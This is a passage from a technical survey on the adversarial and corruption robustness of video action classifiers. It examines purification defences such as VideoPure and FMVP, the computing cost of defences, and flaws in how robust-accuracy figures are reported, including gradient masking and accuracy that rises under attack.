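Kinfu and Vidal adapted an image purifier called APE-GAN to video. Their 3D APE-GAN has a generator G, which turns an attacked clip into a cleaned one, and a discriminator D, which tries to tell cleaned clips from originals. They train the two networks against each other:

$$\min_{\theta_G}\max_{\theta_D}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma_1\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(G(X+\delta),X\big)+\gamma_2\big(\log D(X)-\log D(G(X+\delta))\big)\Big]$$

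The first term keeps the cleaned clip close to the original. A generator trained on this term alone tends to blur details it can't recover, because an average guess has the lowest expected error. The second term discourages blur, since the discriminator can easily detect it. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between the two terms.

In the simplest version, the cleaned clip goes to an ordinary classifier. Generative adversarial training (GAT) trains the generator and classifier together by adding the classification loss on the cleaned clip, $L(F(G(X+\delta)),y)$, to the objective. The results on UCF-101 are:

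| Defence | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D APE-GAN, ordinary classifier | 81.6% | 69.7% | 59.8% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| GAT | 81.1% | 72.6% | 63.8% | 56.6% | 51.3% |

GAT's 63.8% at 8/255 is more than twice the 29.2% that Kinfu and Vidal's best network reached without a generator. However, they note that their test attack optimised the perturbation for the classifier alone, and the generator then changed the perturbed clip. Plain adversarial training had to withstand an attack on the whole system, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The perturbation in GAT's training formula does take the generator into account, so an adaptive test should have been possible.

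Another experiment suggests that the attacks were too weak. Kinfu and Vidal trained a version of GAT on four types of attack and tested it on 100 videos. It classified 79.3% of the clean videos correctly, but between 81.9% and 86.6% under those four attacks. An effective attack should not raise accuracy. The generator may have learned to treat every video as perturbed, which would damage the clean ones. Under flickering, an attack not used in training, accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 42.3% for the undefended network.

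### VideoPure: purification with a diffusion model

VideoPure needs no attacked clips for training. Jiang and colleagues built it on ModelScope, a published video diffusion model trained to remove noise from ordinary videos. Earlier purifiers, such as DiffPure for images, add enough random noise to mask the perturbation and then use a diffusion model to remove both.

VideoPure takes a clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels and returns a label in five steps:

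1. An encoder compresses each frame from 150,528 values to 3,136.
2. The purifier adds noise in six small steps. It uses noise that the diffusion model predicts instead of random noise, and applies the prediction for the first frame to all the others.
3. The diffusion model removes the noise in six steps and estimates the clean video at each one. With the final result, this gives seven estimates.
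4. A gradient step moves each estimate away from the attacked input while keeping neighbouring frames consistent with the estimated motion.
5. A decoder turns the estimates back into clips, and the classifier labels all seven. The most frequent label is the prediction.

The estimate in step 3 comes from reversing the usual formula for adding noise. If $z_0$ is the compressed clip and η the noise, the noisy version is

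$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\eta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $\hat\eta$ is the model's prediction of the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the noise increases.

Repeating the first frame's noise is essential. If every frame gets its own predicted noise, the process is almost reversible and restores the perturbation along with the video. With separate noise for each frame, a non-local network (a 3D CNN with attention-like layers) reached only 36.6% accuracy on UCF-101 under ordinary PGD. Repeating the noise raised this to 94.1%, even without steps 4 and 5.

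Jiang and colleagues tested VideoPure on about 100 videos per dataset, all of which the undefended networks classified correctly. The budget was 4/255. TT is an attack that combines gradients from several reorderings of the clip, and Diffattack computes gradients through the diffusion process in segments. All the columns after TT are adaptive attacks:

| Dataset and network | Clean | PGD | TT | PGD + BPDA | EOT + BPDA | TT + BPDA | PGD + Diffattack |
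|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, non-local | 96% | 94.1% | 55.4% | 100% | 97.0% | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| UCF-101, SlowFast | 98% | 75.2% | 68.3% | 90.1% | 91.0% | 85.1% | 63.4% |
| Kinetics-400, non-local | 91% | 90.0% | 61.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| Kinetics-400, SlowFast | 93% | 82.0% | 66.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 82.0% | 71.0% |

In every row, accuracy is higher under PGD with BPDA than under plain PGD, although an adaptive attack should be at least as strong as an ordinary one. On the non-local network, accuracy under PGD with BPDA is higher than on clean videos. It also stayed at 100% on UCF-101 when the budget rose to 16/255, while accuracy under plain PGD fell to 73.3%. BPDA evidently produces poor gradients for attacking this purifier.

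Step 4 seems to be the main reason. Without voting, adding this step raised accuracy under PGD with BPDA from 39.6% to 99.0%, but lowered it from 94.1% to 85.1% under plain PGD and from 97.0% to 89.1% on clean videos. The step therefore disrupts the attacker's gradients without removing more of the perturbation. Jiang and colleagues present this disruption as one of the method's aims.

An attacker who knows about the purifier can still use an attack that ignores it, so the lowest result in each row, between 55.4% and 66.0%, is a better guide to robustness than the 82.3% average that Jiang and colleagues report. Even the lowest result is only an upper bound on robustness. VideoPure also reached 73.3% under AutoAttack, but that test covered only 30 videos because one component of the attack took 10.3 hours per video.

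Purifying and classifying a video took 8.5 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, compared with 37.8 seconds for DiffPure using the same diffusion model.

### FMVP: masking and flow matching

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*, start from a problem with learning to clean attacked clips directly. Attacked and clean clips are so similar that a network can get a low error by changing almost nothing. FMVP therefore first destroys part of the attacked clip, which has 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels:

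$$x_0=m\odot x_{\text{adv}}+(1-m)\odot\eta$$

The random mask m is 1 for values to keep and 0 for values to replace with noise η. Replacing some values breaks up the perturbation but leaves enough of the picture to reconstruct the rest. The paper's text says to keep 20% to 60% of the values during training, but its printed algorithm keeps 40% to 80% with the same settings.

A 3D network then learns to move the masked clip $x_0$ in a straight line to the clean clip $x_1$. This is flow matching. At a random point along the line, the network $v_\theta$ predicts the direction and distance from start to finish:

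$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|_2^2,\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

To clean a new video, FMVP starts from the video's masked version and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the network's prediction. If a noise value is −0.4 and the clean value is 0.6, the correct prediction is 1.0, so each step adds 0.1. The cleaned clip then goes to the unchanged classifier.

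A second loss compares the predicted and correct movements separately for coarse and fine content. Its weight falls from 1.1 for the broadest shapes to about 0.1 for the finest detail, where PGD perturbations are most prominent. Failing to reproduce that detail exactly therefore adds little to the loss.

Tang and colleagues trained three versions of the purifier. Two learned from clips attacked with PGD or with CW, an attack that searches for a very small perturbation. The third learned only from clean clips with noise in the masked areas. The table gives the results for C3D, an older 3D CNN, on UCF-101. The PGD and DiffHammer attacks had a budget of 8/255. DiffHammer is an adaptive attack on diffusion purifiers that averages gradients over random runs, and clean accuracy comes from the PGD experiment:

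| Version | Clean | PGD | CW | DiffHammer (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD | 95% | 84% | 79% | 20% |
| Trained on CW | 96% | 72% | 89% | 16% |
| Trained without attacks | 96% | 78% | 83% | 31% |

The version of FMVP trained without attacks had the highest accuracy under the adaptive attack, DiffHammer, with 31% on UCF-101 and 33% on HMDB-51. DiffPure's accuracy was 8% to 13%. Tang and colleagues summarize FMVP's accuracy as 87.5% under PGD, 89.5% under CW and 32.0% under DiffHammer, averaged over the two datasets, but each figure comes from a different version, so no single version achieves all three.

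They also define robust accuracy differently, as the share of successfully attacked videos that the purifier restores. This should be close to the usual measure under ordinary PGD, because that attack succeeds on nearly every video. Its meaning is less clear for DiffHammer, which attacks the purifier and classifier together.

Even 31% may be too high. DiffHammer computed its gradients through four cleaning steps to save memory, but the test used ten, so the attack targeted a slightly different purifier. The purifier was also trained on a random 60% of the clips in both datasets. Many UCF-101 videos share a person or background, so the training clips probably included scenes much like those in the test.

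Cleaning a video took 1.44 seconds on an RTX 4090, and using more than 12 steps did not improve accuracy. The size of the network's first prediction separated attacked from clean videos with an AUROC of 0.98 for PGD attacks and 0.79 for CW attacks. A system could use this to clean only suspicious videos, although an attacker could then try to fool the detector too.

### Temporal shuffling

Reordering the frames is a much simpler defence, which works because perturbations depend on frame order more than 3D CNNs do. Hwang and colleagues build a new clip from groups of consecutive frames, taking each group from a random place nearby in the original. With their settings for I3D, frames 9 to 12 of the new clip are four consecutive frames from the original, starting at any frame from 6 to 12 except 9. The classifier labels ten shuffled versions, and the defence combines the predictions.

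On the Kinetics-400 videos that all the undefended networks had classified correctly, I3D kept 97.7% accuracy without an attack and 94.1% under an ordinary attack at 4/255. X3D kept 90.8% without an attack and 37.6% under the same attack. Hwang and colleagues report 97.6% for I3D and 52.2% for X3D under EOT. They suggest that EOT fails because there are too many possible frame orders to cover.

Later tests contradict this. Using EOT and BPDA at the same budget, Jiang and colleagues reduced accuracy with shuffling to 3.0% on Kinetics-400 and 5.9% on UCF-101. Both studies tested SlowFast on Kinetics-400, and its accuracy was 94.8% in the original and 3.0% in the retest. Tang and colleagues found accuracy between 3% and 7% under DiffHammer. The original EOT attack was probably too weak, because it left all four networks more accurate than the attack that ignored the defence. An attacker only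 needs to find a perturbation that works for most orders, without trying them all.

Shuffling would probably also lower clean accuracy much more on Something-Something, where the order of the frames often determines the label.

### When purification costs more than adversarial training

The one-off cost of adversarial training can be compared with the running cost of purification. Let $T_{\text{AT}}$ be the time for adversarial training, $T_P$ the time for training the purifier and $t_P$ the extra time per video. Purification becomes more expensive after

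$$n=\frac{T_{\text{AT}}-T_P}{t_P}$$

predictions. For $T_{\text{AT}}$, the table below uses the PGD-AT runs by Wang and colleagues on UCF-101, which took 102 minutes for 3D ResNet-18 and 372 minutes for Video Swin.

SecVid, the lighter purifier by Song and colleagues, first uses a small CNN to expand each frame into a larger representation in which most values are zero or close to it. It then compresses this representation by replacing its values with the nearest of 1,024 stored ones, and another CNN rebuilds the frame. On UCF-101, SecVid increased C3D's time per video from 6.21 to 13.72 milliseconds and lowered clean accuracy from 78.3% to 73.7%. Song and colleagues tested it mainly against black-box attacks.

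| Purifier | Extra time per video | Predictions to match PGD-AT, 3D ResNet-18 | Predictions to match PGD-AT, Video Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecVid | 0.0075 s | 815,000 | 3.0 million |
| FMVP | 1.44 s | 4,250 | 15,500 |
| VideoPure | 8.5 s | 720 | 2,600 |
| DiffPure | 37.8 s | 160 | 590 |

The calculation assumes that a classifier already exists, that each prediction uses one clip, and that an hour counts the same on any of the graphics cards. It also sets $T_P$ to zero. FMVP and SecVid need training, so purification with them exceeds adversarial training in computing time after somewhat fewer predictions than the table shows. Averaging predictions over several clips of a video would also lower the number. If Wang and colleagues trained on four GPUs instead of one, all the numbers of predictions would be four times as high.

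The purification times are also uncertain. Song and colleagues measured 0.46 seconds per video for DiffPure, about 1/80 of the time Jiang and colleagues measured, so the time depends heavily on the software and settings. At 0.46 seconds per video, DiffPure would use as much computing time as training 3D ResNet-18 after about 13,500 predictions instead of 160.

These numbers are small for continuous use. A camera system that classifies one clip per second would reach FMVP's 4,250 predictions in 71 minutes and VideoPure's 720 in 12 minutes. If the measured times held, the system would need two graphics cards to keep up using FMVP, or nine using VideoPure.

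Purification compares better when adversarial training takes a lot of computing time or the classifier makes few predictions. By the earlier estimate, adversarial training of Video Swin-B on Kinetics-400 takes almost 21 days on an A100. At 8.5 seconds per video, VideoPure would use as much time after about 210,000 predictions, or 2.4 days of the camera's output. Sharing a purifier among several classifiers also helps, because each would otherwise need its own adversarial training. With ten classifiers, the purifier can handle ten times as many predictions in total before it takes more computing time than training.

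However, defences that need the same amount of computing don't necessarily protect equally well. FMVP's 31% accuracy under an adaptive attack at 8/255 is close to the 29.2% that Kinfu and Vidal's increasing curriculum reached under PGD, and FMVP's clean accuracy was much higher. But Tang and colleagues tested FMVP only on videos that the undefended classifier had labelled correctly, which raises both of its figures, and the two groups used different networks and attacks.

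## How reliable the reported robustness figures are

Reported robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and the gap between them depends on how thoroughly the attack searched. The attacks used in the video papers differ widely in thoroughness. Kinfu and Vidal object that Lo and Patel tested MultiBN only against weak attacks, which took five steps. Nafez and colleagues used 1,000 steps to test FrameShield.

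### What a sound test needs

The attack needs enough steps that adding more no longer lowers accuracy. Doubling the number of steps is one way to check this. It also helps to repeat the attack from several random starts and count a video as robust only if every attempt fails. The step size has to suit the network and the budget. Kinfu and Vidal tuned it separately for each test budget, but most other video papers use one setting without explaining how it was chosen.

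A quick way to check an attack's strength is to run it on an undefended network, where accuracy should drop almost to zero. In the VFAT-WS experiments by Wang and colleagues, PGD with a budget of 10/255 left an undefended Video Swin with 12.75% accuracy on UCF-101, while AutoAttack left it with 3.30%. Their PGD attack was therefore too weak for this network even before a defence made adversarial examples harder to find.

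If a defence adds a purifier, a selector or random choices, the test also needs an adaptive attack on the whole system.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, removes much of the tuning needed to test a defence. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size as they run. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. An input counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. AutoAttack is a good minimum standard for an ordinary classifier, but testing a purifier or a randomised defence still requires an attack designed for it.

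A paper should also state how many videos it tested, how it chose them, and whether it excluded those the network already misclassified. For an accuracy p measured on N videos, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At 80% accuracy, this is 4 percentage points for 100 videos and 0.65 points for the 3,783 videos of the usual UCF-101 test split. A result of 80% on 100 videos is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 72% to 88%. Kinfu and Vidal's comparison of attack types used 100 videos, as did most of the VideoPure tests.

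Wang and colleagues' UCF-101 results differ in steps of 0.11 percentage points, which implies a test set of about 910 videos. Nearly all their HMDB-51 results are likewise consistent with a test set of 1,355 videos, whereas the usual split has 1,530.

### Gradient masking

A defence can also look strong because of gradient masking. Perturbations that fool the network still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient doesn't find them.

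It can happen even in an ordinary classifier. If $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class k, the derivative of the usual classification loss with respect to the score of that class is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct label, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every derivative nearly vanishes. Rounding errors can then turn the pixel gradients into zeros or noise, and PGD makes no progress. One of AutoAttack's versions of PGD avoids this by using a loss based on the differences between the scores, which doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. Purifiers can mask gradients more severely, because they may contain random steps or operations with no useful derivative.

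Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2018 that many published image defences appeared robust because of this problem. Kinfu and Vidal cite this work as a reason to distrust defences that transform the input or randomly switch off parts of the network. The 2018 paper also describes several warning signs of the problem, some of which appear in results for video.

An attack with many steps should lower accuracy at least as much as one with a single step. But the iterative version of the frame saliency attack left accuracy 0.5 to 2.6 points higher than the one-shot version for all four defences that Kinfu and Vidal tested, and 0.1 to 0.9 points higher in all six of Wang and colleagues' UCF-101 tests on 3D ResNet-18. This is only a mild warning about the reported figures, because the differences are small and the iterative attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

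Accuracy should also fall clearly as the budget grows. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every frame a uniform grey, after which no classifier can beat guessing. Kinfu and Vidal's network trained at 8/255 drops from 23.3% to 10.6% when the test budget rises from 8/255 to 15/255. Between 10/255 and 16/255, Wang and colleagues' 3D ResNet-18 with PGD-AT loses only 1.5 points under PGD, from 39.78% to 38.24%, but 5.9 points under AutoAttack, so its accuracy is less stable than it appears under PGD.

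The PGD results may be nearly flat because the attack's steps were too few or too small to use the larger budgets. Wang and colleagues do not report the number of steps or the step size of their test attack.

A robustness figure may also be unreliable if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if an adaptive attack does less damage than an ordinary one. In both VideoPure and the original tests of temporal shuffling, the adaptive attack did less damage.

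### When attacked videos score higher than clean ones

There is one check that needs no new experiments. An attacker may always leave a video unchanged, because δ = 0 lies within every budget. The worst-case accuracy on a set of videos therefore can't exceed the clean accuracy on the same set:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[F(X_n+\delta;\theta)=y_n\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[F(X_n;\theta)=y_n\big]$$

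Many of Wang and colleagues' results on HMDB-51 fail this check. These are the accuracies on clean videos and under attacks with a budget of 10/255:

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 15.72% | 26.42% | 11.81% |
| 3D ResNet-18 | OUD | 20.81% | 25.83% | 13.43% |
| 3D ResNet-18 | AAT | 18.08% | 27.44% | 11.68% |
| 3D ResNet-18 | VFAT-WS | 36.90% | 31.59% | 29.15% |
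| 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 15.42% | 27.31% | 11.59% |
| 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | OUD | 11.07% | 27.60% | 8.19% |
| 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | AAT | 15.20% | 27.45% | 11.37% |
| 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | VFAT-WS | 36.68% | 30.41% | 28.27% |
| Video Swin | PGD-AT | 18.52% | 32.18% | 11.81% |
| Video Swin | OUD | 21.70% | 32.40% | 14.54% |
| Video Swin | AAT | 22.73% | 36.53% | 14.24% |
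| Video Swin | VFAT-WS | 48.04% | 39.26% | 35.72% |

All nine networks trained with multi-step attacks are more accurate under PGD than on clean videos at every budget up to 16/255. If the test set has 1,355 videos, 3D ResNet-18 with PGD-AT classified 213 of them correctly without an attack and 358 under attack, so PGD must have corrected at least 145 wrong predictions. The problem is much rarer on UCF-101, where it affects Video Swin with PGD-AT (40.22% clean, 43.74% under PGD) and with OUD (39.12% and 43.08%). VFAT-WS on the pre-activation network is also more accurate under PGD, but only by the equivalent of one video.

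In Kinfu and Vidal's comparison of attack types, GAT, which trains a purifying generator together with the classifier, was also more accurate on attacked videos than on clean ones. Its accuracy was 79.3% on clean videos, 85.1% and 86.3% under the two frame saliency attacks, 86.6% under the border attack and 81.9% under masked patches. Their AAT network and their separately trained generator used the same four attacks in training, but both were more accurate on clean videos, with nearly 93% clean accuracy and no more than 80.2% under any attack.

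One possible cause is training only on attacked clips. PGD-AT never updates the weights on an unaltered clip, so clean videos may differ too much from the clips the network was trained on. VFAT-WS trains on clips with and without the perturbation, and it passes the check on HMDB-51. But training only on attacked clips can't be a sufficient cause, because image networks trained only on attacked pictures normally do much better on clean ones, and so does Wang and colleagues' 3D ResNet-18 on UCF-101.

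Batch normalisation could have a similar effect, because the averages it stores from attacked clips may be wrong for clean ones. Results would also differ if the evaluation code used stored averages for the clean test and averages computed from the current batch for the attack. However, Video Swin shows the same problem, and it stores no such averages.

A third possible explanation is label leakage, which Kurakin and colleagues described for images. The attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, and a network may learn to use it. They observed this with single-step attacks, whose perturbations are easy to predict. In the HMDB-51 table, however, the multi-step methods fail the check and the single-step method passes, which is the opposite of what one would expect from label leakage.

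The clean and attacked results could also come from different videos, or from different frames of the same videos. Kinfu and Vidal report a clean accuracy of 79.3%, but one network tested once on 100 videos should get a whole-number percentage. Their figure is therefore probably an average over several runs, which may have used different samples.

A few measurements would distinguish between these explanations. If random noise of the same size also raises accuracy, the network has adapted to perturbed input of any kind. If only perturbations computed from the correct label raise it, label leakage is more likely. Recomputing the stored averages on clean clips would test whether normalisation is the cause.

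A video should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly both before and after the attack. Robust accuracy then cannot exceed clean accuracy. Under this rule, the HMDB-51 robust accuracy of 3D ResNet-18 with PGD-AT is at most 15.72%, and GAT's is at most 79.3%. The published AutoAttack code follows the rule because it attacks only the inputs that the network gets right. Its results therefore never show robust accuracy above clean accuracy, whether or not the network has the underlying problem.

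### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

This difference in counting explains part of the gap between PGD and AutoAttack in the table. For 3D ResNet-18 with PGD-AT, the gap is 14.6 points. If both tests used the same clips, at least 10.7 of those points come from videos that the network misclassified before the attack.

The gap is also large on UCF-101, where the adversarially trained networks score between 4 and 21 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack at a budget of 16/255. Corrected predictions can't be shown to explain this gap. The gap was only 1.5 points for the ordinary PGD-AT model in the same group's later study of mixture-of-experts models, which used a budget of 8/255.

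The choice of attack also changes the ranking. These are Wang and colleagues' results for Video Swin on UCF-101 at 16/255:

| Training | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 39.34% | 22.09% |
| OUD | 38.13% | 20.77% |
| AAT | 36.37% | 20.55% |
| VFAT-S | 36.26% | 23.74% |
| VFAT-WS | 41.21% | 37.25% |

VFAT-S ranks last under PGD but second under AutoAttack. VFAT-WS leads PGD-AT by 1.9 points under PGD and by 15.2 points under AutoAttack, so its advantage depends mostly on the AutoAttack result. AutoAttack is the more credible of the two tests, but it should still be repeated on the full test set, with the settings reported.

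### A black-box attack on defended networks

An attack that doesn't need the network's gradients can reveal some kinds of gradient masking. AstFocus, the black-box attack that selects frames and regions, estimates the gradient from changes in the network's confidence score. Wei and colleagues ran it on C3D with several defences, using 50 HMDB-51 videos that the undefended network had classified correctly and at most 15,000 queries per video.

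| Defence | Videos fooled | Mean queries | Mean change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 3,628 | 3.8/255 |
| PGD-AT | 60% | 7,005 | 4.8/255 |
| OUD | 72% | 6,283 | 5.1/255 |
| AdvIT | 70% | 2,802 | 3.5/255 |

AdvIT detects suspicious videos and blocks them before they reach the classifier, which can end an attack early and so lower the number of queries. PGD-AT was the best of the three defences, but its lead over OUD was six videos out of 50 and could easily be due to chance.

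Wei and colleagues include failed attacks in their average query counts, so the higher averages don't show that every attack became harder. If each failure used all 15,000 queries, the 20 failures against PGD-AT account for 6,000 of the 7,005 queries per video, and the 30 successful attacks needed about 1,700 each. Successful attacks on the undefended network needed more, roughly 2,600 each. PGD-AT seems to have protected some videos well and left others as easy to attack as before.

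These results raise some doubt about the white-box tests on the same dataset. Under the black-box attack AstFocus, PGD-AT still classified 40% of the videos correctly and OUD 28%. In Wang and colleagues' tests on 3D ResNet-18, the same two methods kept 75% and 65% of their correct predictions under AutoAttack at 10/255. If a black-box attack did more damage than AutoAttack to the same network, that would be strong evidence of gradient masking. Here the networks, training runs and attack limits differ, so the comparison is only a reason to run both attacks on one model.

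### VCR-Bench

Differences like these led Plinskiy and colleagues to build VCR-Bench, an open-source benchmark that tests video classifiers under one protocol. It covers 30 models, 14 attacks and 10 defences. It specifies details that papers often leave out, such as which frames the classifier receives and how it combines the predictions for several clips, and it records the settings of every run.

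The published results use a fixed random sample of 100 Kinetics-400 videos. White-box attacks have a budget of 8/255 and 20 iterations, and black-box attacks have 200. Attack success is the share of correct predictions that the attack overturns, and robust accuracy follows from it, so it can't exceed clean accuracy. The table gives the averages over all attacks for each model, from most to least resistant:

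| Model | Family | Clean | Attack success | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | Transformer | 80.0% | 49.5% | 40.4% |
| TSM | CNN | 63.1% | 54.9% | 28.5% |
| TSN | CNN | 67.8% | 58.4% | 28.2% |
| TPN | CNN | 63.1% | 59.6% | 25.5% |
| ONE-PEACE | Transformer | 71.1% | 60.7% | 28.0% |
| Video Swin | Transformer | 74.8% | 62.0% | 28.4% |
| TSM with non-local blocks | CNN | 62.6% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
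| VideoMAEv2 | Transformer | 84.1% | 66.0% | 28.6% |
| TimeSformer | Transformer | 75.2% | 66.1% | 25.5% |
| ILA | Transformer | 79.6% | 66.2% | 27.0% |
| TANet | CNN | 60.6% | 67.0% | 20.0% |
| MViTv2 | Transformer | 75.7% | 67.6% | 24.5% |
| UniFormer | Transformer | 76.5% | 68.4% | 24.2% |
| UniFormerV2 | Transformer | 86.7% | 68.9% | 27.0% |
| VideoMAE | Transformer | 76.7% | 69.1% | 23.7% |
| C2D | CNN | 66.9% | 69.2% | 20.6% |
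| ActionCLIP | Transformer | 66.9% | 72.4% | 18.5% |
| AMD | Transformer | 77.8% | 72.6% | 21.3% |
| R(2+1)D | CNN | 47.0% | 76.9% | 10.8% |

Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that the choice between a CNN and a Transformer matters less than how a model combines evidence over time. Their results fit the idea that the choice between the two matters little. If hybrid designs are counted as Transformers, attacks succeed on average against 64% of the CNNs' correct predictions and 66% of the Transformers'. The Transformers have higher robust accuracy (26% compared with 22%) because their clean accuracy is higher.

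The second half of the explanation has less support. TSN largely ignores the order of frames and averages its predictions for them, yet it is the third most resistant model. C2D also processes frames mostly one by one, but attacks on it succeed 11 points more often than attacks on TSN. Adding non-local blocks, which compare distant parts of the clip, raised attack success on TSM by 9 points, and this is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the table. Testing the explanation properly would require training one network several times and changing only how it combines frames.

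TAdaFormer's lead could also shrink under longer attacks. Attacks on it took an average of 18.9 of the 20 allowed iterations, compared with 13.3 for TimeSformer, so many probably ran out of iterations. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that longer attacks or larger budgets may change the ranking. Attacks that run longer may also build up larger perturbations, which could explain why TAdaFormer's attacked videos were more distorted. Plinskiy and colleagues attribute this distortion to the model's resistance.

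The averages over attacks also hide how badly the models do against the strongest ones. The next table gives robust accuracy averaged over the models, with six input transformations as defences. I-FGSM is PGD without a random start. MI-FGSM and AMI-FGSM are variants of I-FGSM. The Korhonen and Zhang attacks come from research on fooling image-quality models, and StAdv shifts pixels instead of changing their colour.

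| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | AMI-FGSM | Korhonen | StAdv | Zhang (DISTS) | Zhang (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 67.0% | 65.0% | 3.8% |
| Crop and resize | 9.2% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 56.0% | 71.4% | 71.0% | 6.8% |
| Flip | 5.5% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 10.9% | 66.6% | 63.5% | 4.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 34.7% | 61.8% | 61.1% | 4.4% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% | 58.0% | 63.5% | 64.2% | 8.0% |
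| Frame shuffling | 5.3% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 24.9% | 67.2% | 68.7% | 3.6% |
| Median over time | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 8.7% | 61.8% | 60.5% | 2.9% |

Five attacks reduce an undefended model's accuracy to below 10%, while StAdv and the DISTS version of Zhang's attack change only 10% to 13% of its correct predictions. Averaging over such different attacks gives robust accuracies of 20% to 30%, which are a poor guide to accuracy under any one of them. AutoAttack counts a video as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, and this rule would give much lower figures.

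The transformations help little. Rotation works best against the I-FGSM family but reaches only 23.3% accuracy, and it appears from the figures to lower clean accuracy from about 74% to 69%. Taking the median over time makes every attack more effective. Shuffling raises accuracy under I-FGSM by 0.1 points, consistent with later tests that broke this defence. The transformations look much better against the Korhonen attack, where rotation raises accuracy from 9.2% to 58.0%, so rotation could have looked like a strong defence if a paper had tested only this attack.

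Plinskiy and colleagues say they use adaptive attacks where they can compute or approximate the gradient through a defence, but the table doesn't show which results used them. Small differences between models are unreliable because the sample has 100 videos. The 14 attacks include Square Attack but not the full AutoAttack.

The benchmark still lacks an adversarially trained network. Adding one would not require a new type of defence, because the software would treat it like any other classifier. Plinskiy and colleagues have also extended the code to UCF-101 and Something-Something v2. Researchers could therefore compare networks trained with PGD-AT, the increasing curriculum and VFAT-WS on UCF-101 under the same attacks, without first running adversarial training on Kinetics-400.

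## Corruption robustness of CNNs and Transformers

Two benchmarks measure how robust video classifiers are to common corruptions, such as rain, camera shake, heavy compression or a bad network connection. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses parts of two datasets, and *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2023) uses four full datasets. In the main experiments of both, the networks are trained only on clean video and then tested on corrupted video, because developers rarely know in advance which corruptions a system will face.

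### How the corruptions are made

Both benchmarks follow the design of ImageNet-C, an image test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. A program applies each corruption at each level to the clean test videos. The labels stay the same and every corrupted video has a clean original, so a drop in accuracy can only come from the corruption.

| Damage | Yi and colleagues | Schiappa and colleagues |
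|---|---|---|
| Noise | Shot | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle |
| Blur | Motion | Defocus, motion, zoom |
| Weather and light | Rain, fog, brightness, contrast, saturation | – |
| Compression | H.265 at a set bit rate, H.265 at a set quality | JPEG, MPEG-1, MPEG-2 |
| Transmission | Bit errors, packet loss | Frozen frames |
| Timing and order | Lower frame rate | Skipped frames, reversal, two kinds of shuffling |
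| Camera | – | Fixed tilt, rotation that varies by frame, shaking |

Noise, fog and brightness changes are spatial corruptions, which act on each frame separately. Packet loss is temporal, because an error in one frame spreads to the frames that the decoder reconstructs from it. Motion blur can belong to either group. Yi and colleagues generate it from several consecutive frames and count it as temporal, while Schiappa and colleagues apply a blur filter to each frame and count it as spatial.

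Severity controls a different parameter for each corruption. It sets the standard deviation for Gaussian noise and the radius of the blurred disc for defocus blur. For shuffling within segments, it sets the segment length, from 4 frames at level 1 to 64 at level 5. With four-frame segments, frames 1 to 8 might become 3, 1, 4, 2, 6, 8, 5, 7. The other kind of shuffling reorders whole segments but keeps the frame order within them, so the same frames could become 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4. This kind is more severe when the segments are shorter.

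The two benchmarks use different severity settings, so the same corruption name can refer to different amounts of damage. Under shot noise, the small 3D CNN X3D keeps 53% of its clean accuracy in one benchmark and 79% in the other. Differences in the X3D versions and test videos may explain part of this gap, but results from the two benchmarks can't be compared in the same table.

### Absolute and relative robustness

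Let $A_0$ be a network's accuracy on clean videos and $A_{c,s}$ its accuracy under corruption c at severity s, both in percent. Yi and colleagues average over all $N_c$ corruptions and $N_s$ severities, then divide by the clean accuracy:

$$\text{mPC}=\frac{1}{N_cN_s}\sum_{c}\sum_{s}A_{c,s},\qquad \text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{A_0}$$

The letters stand for mean and relative performance under corruption. Schiappa and colleagues define absolute and relative robustness for each corruption and severity:

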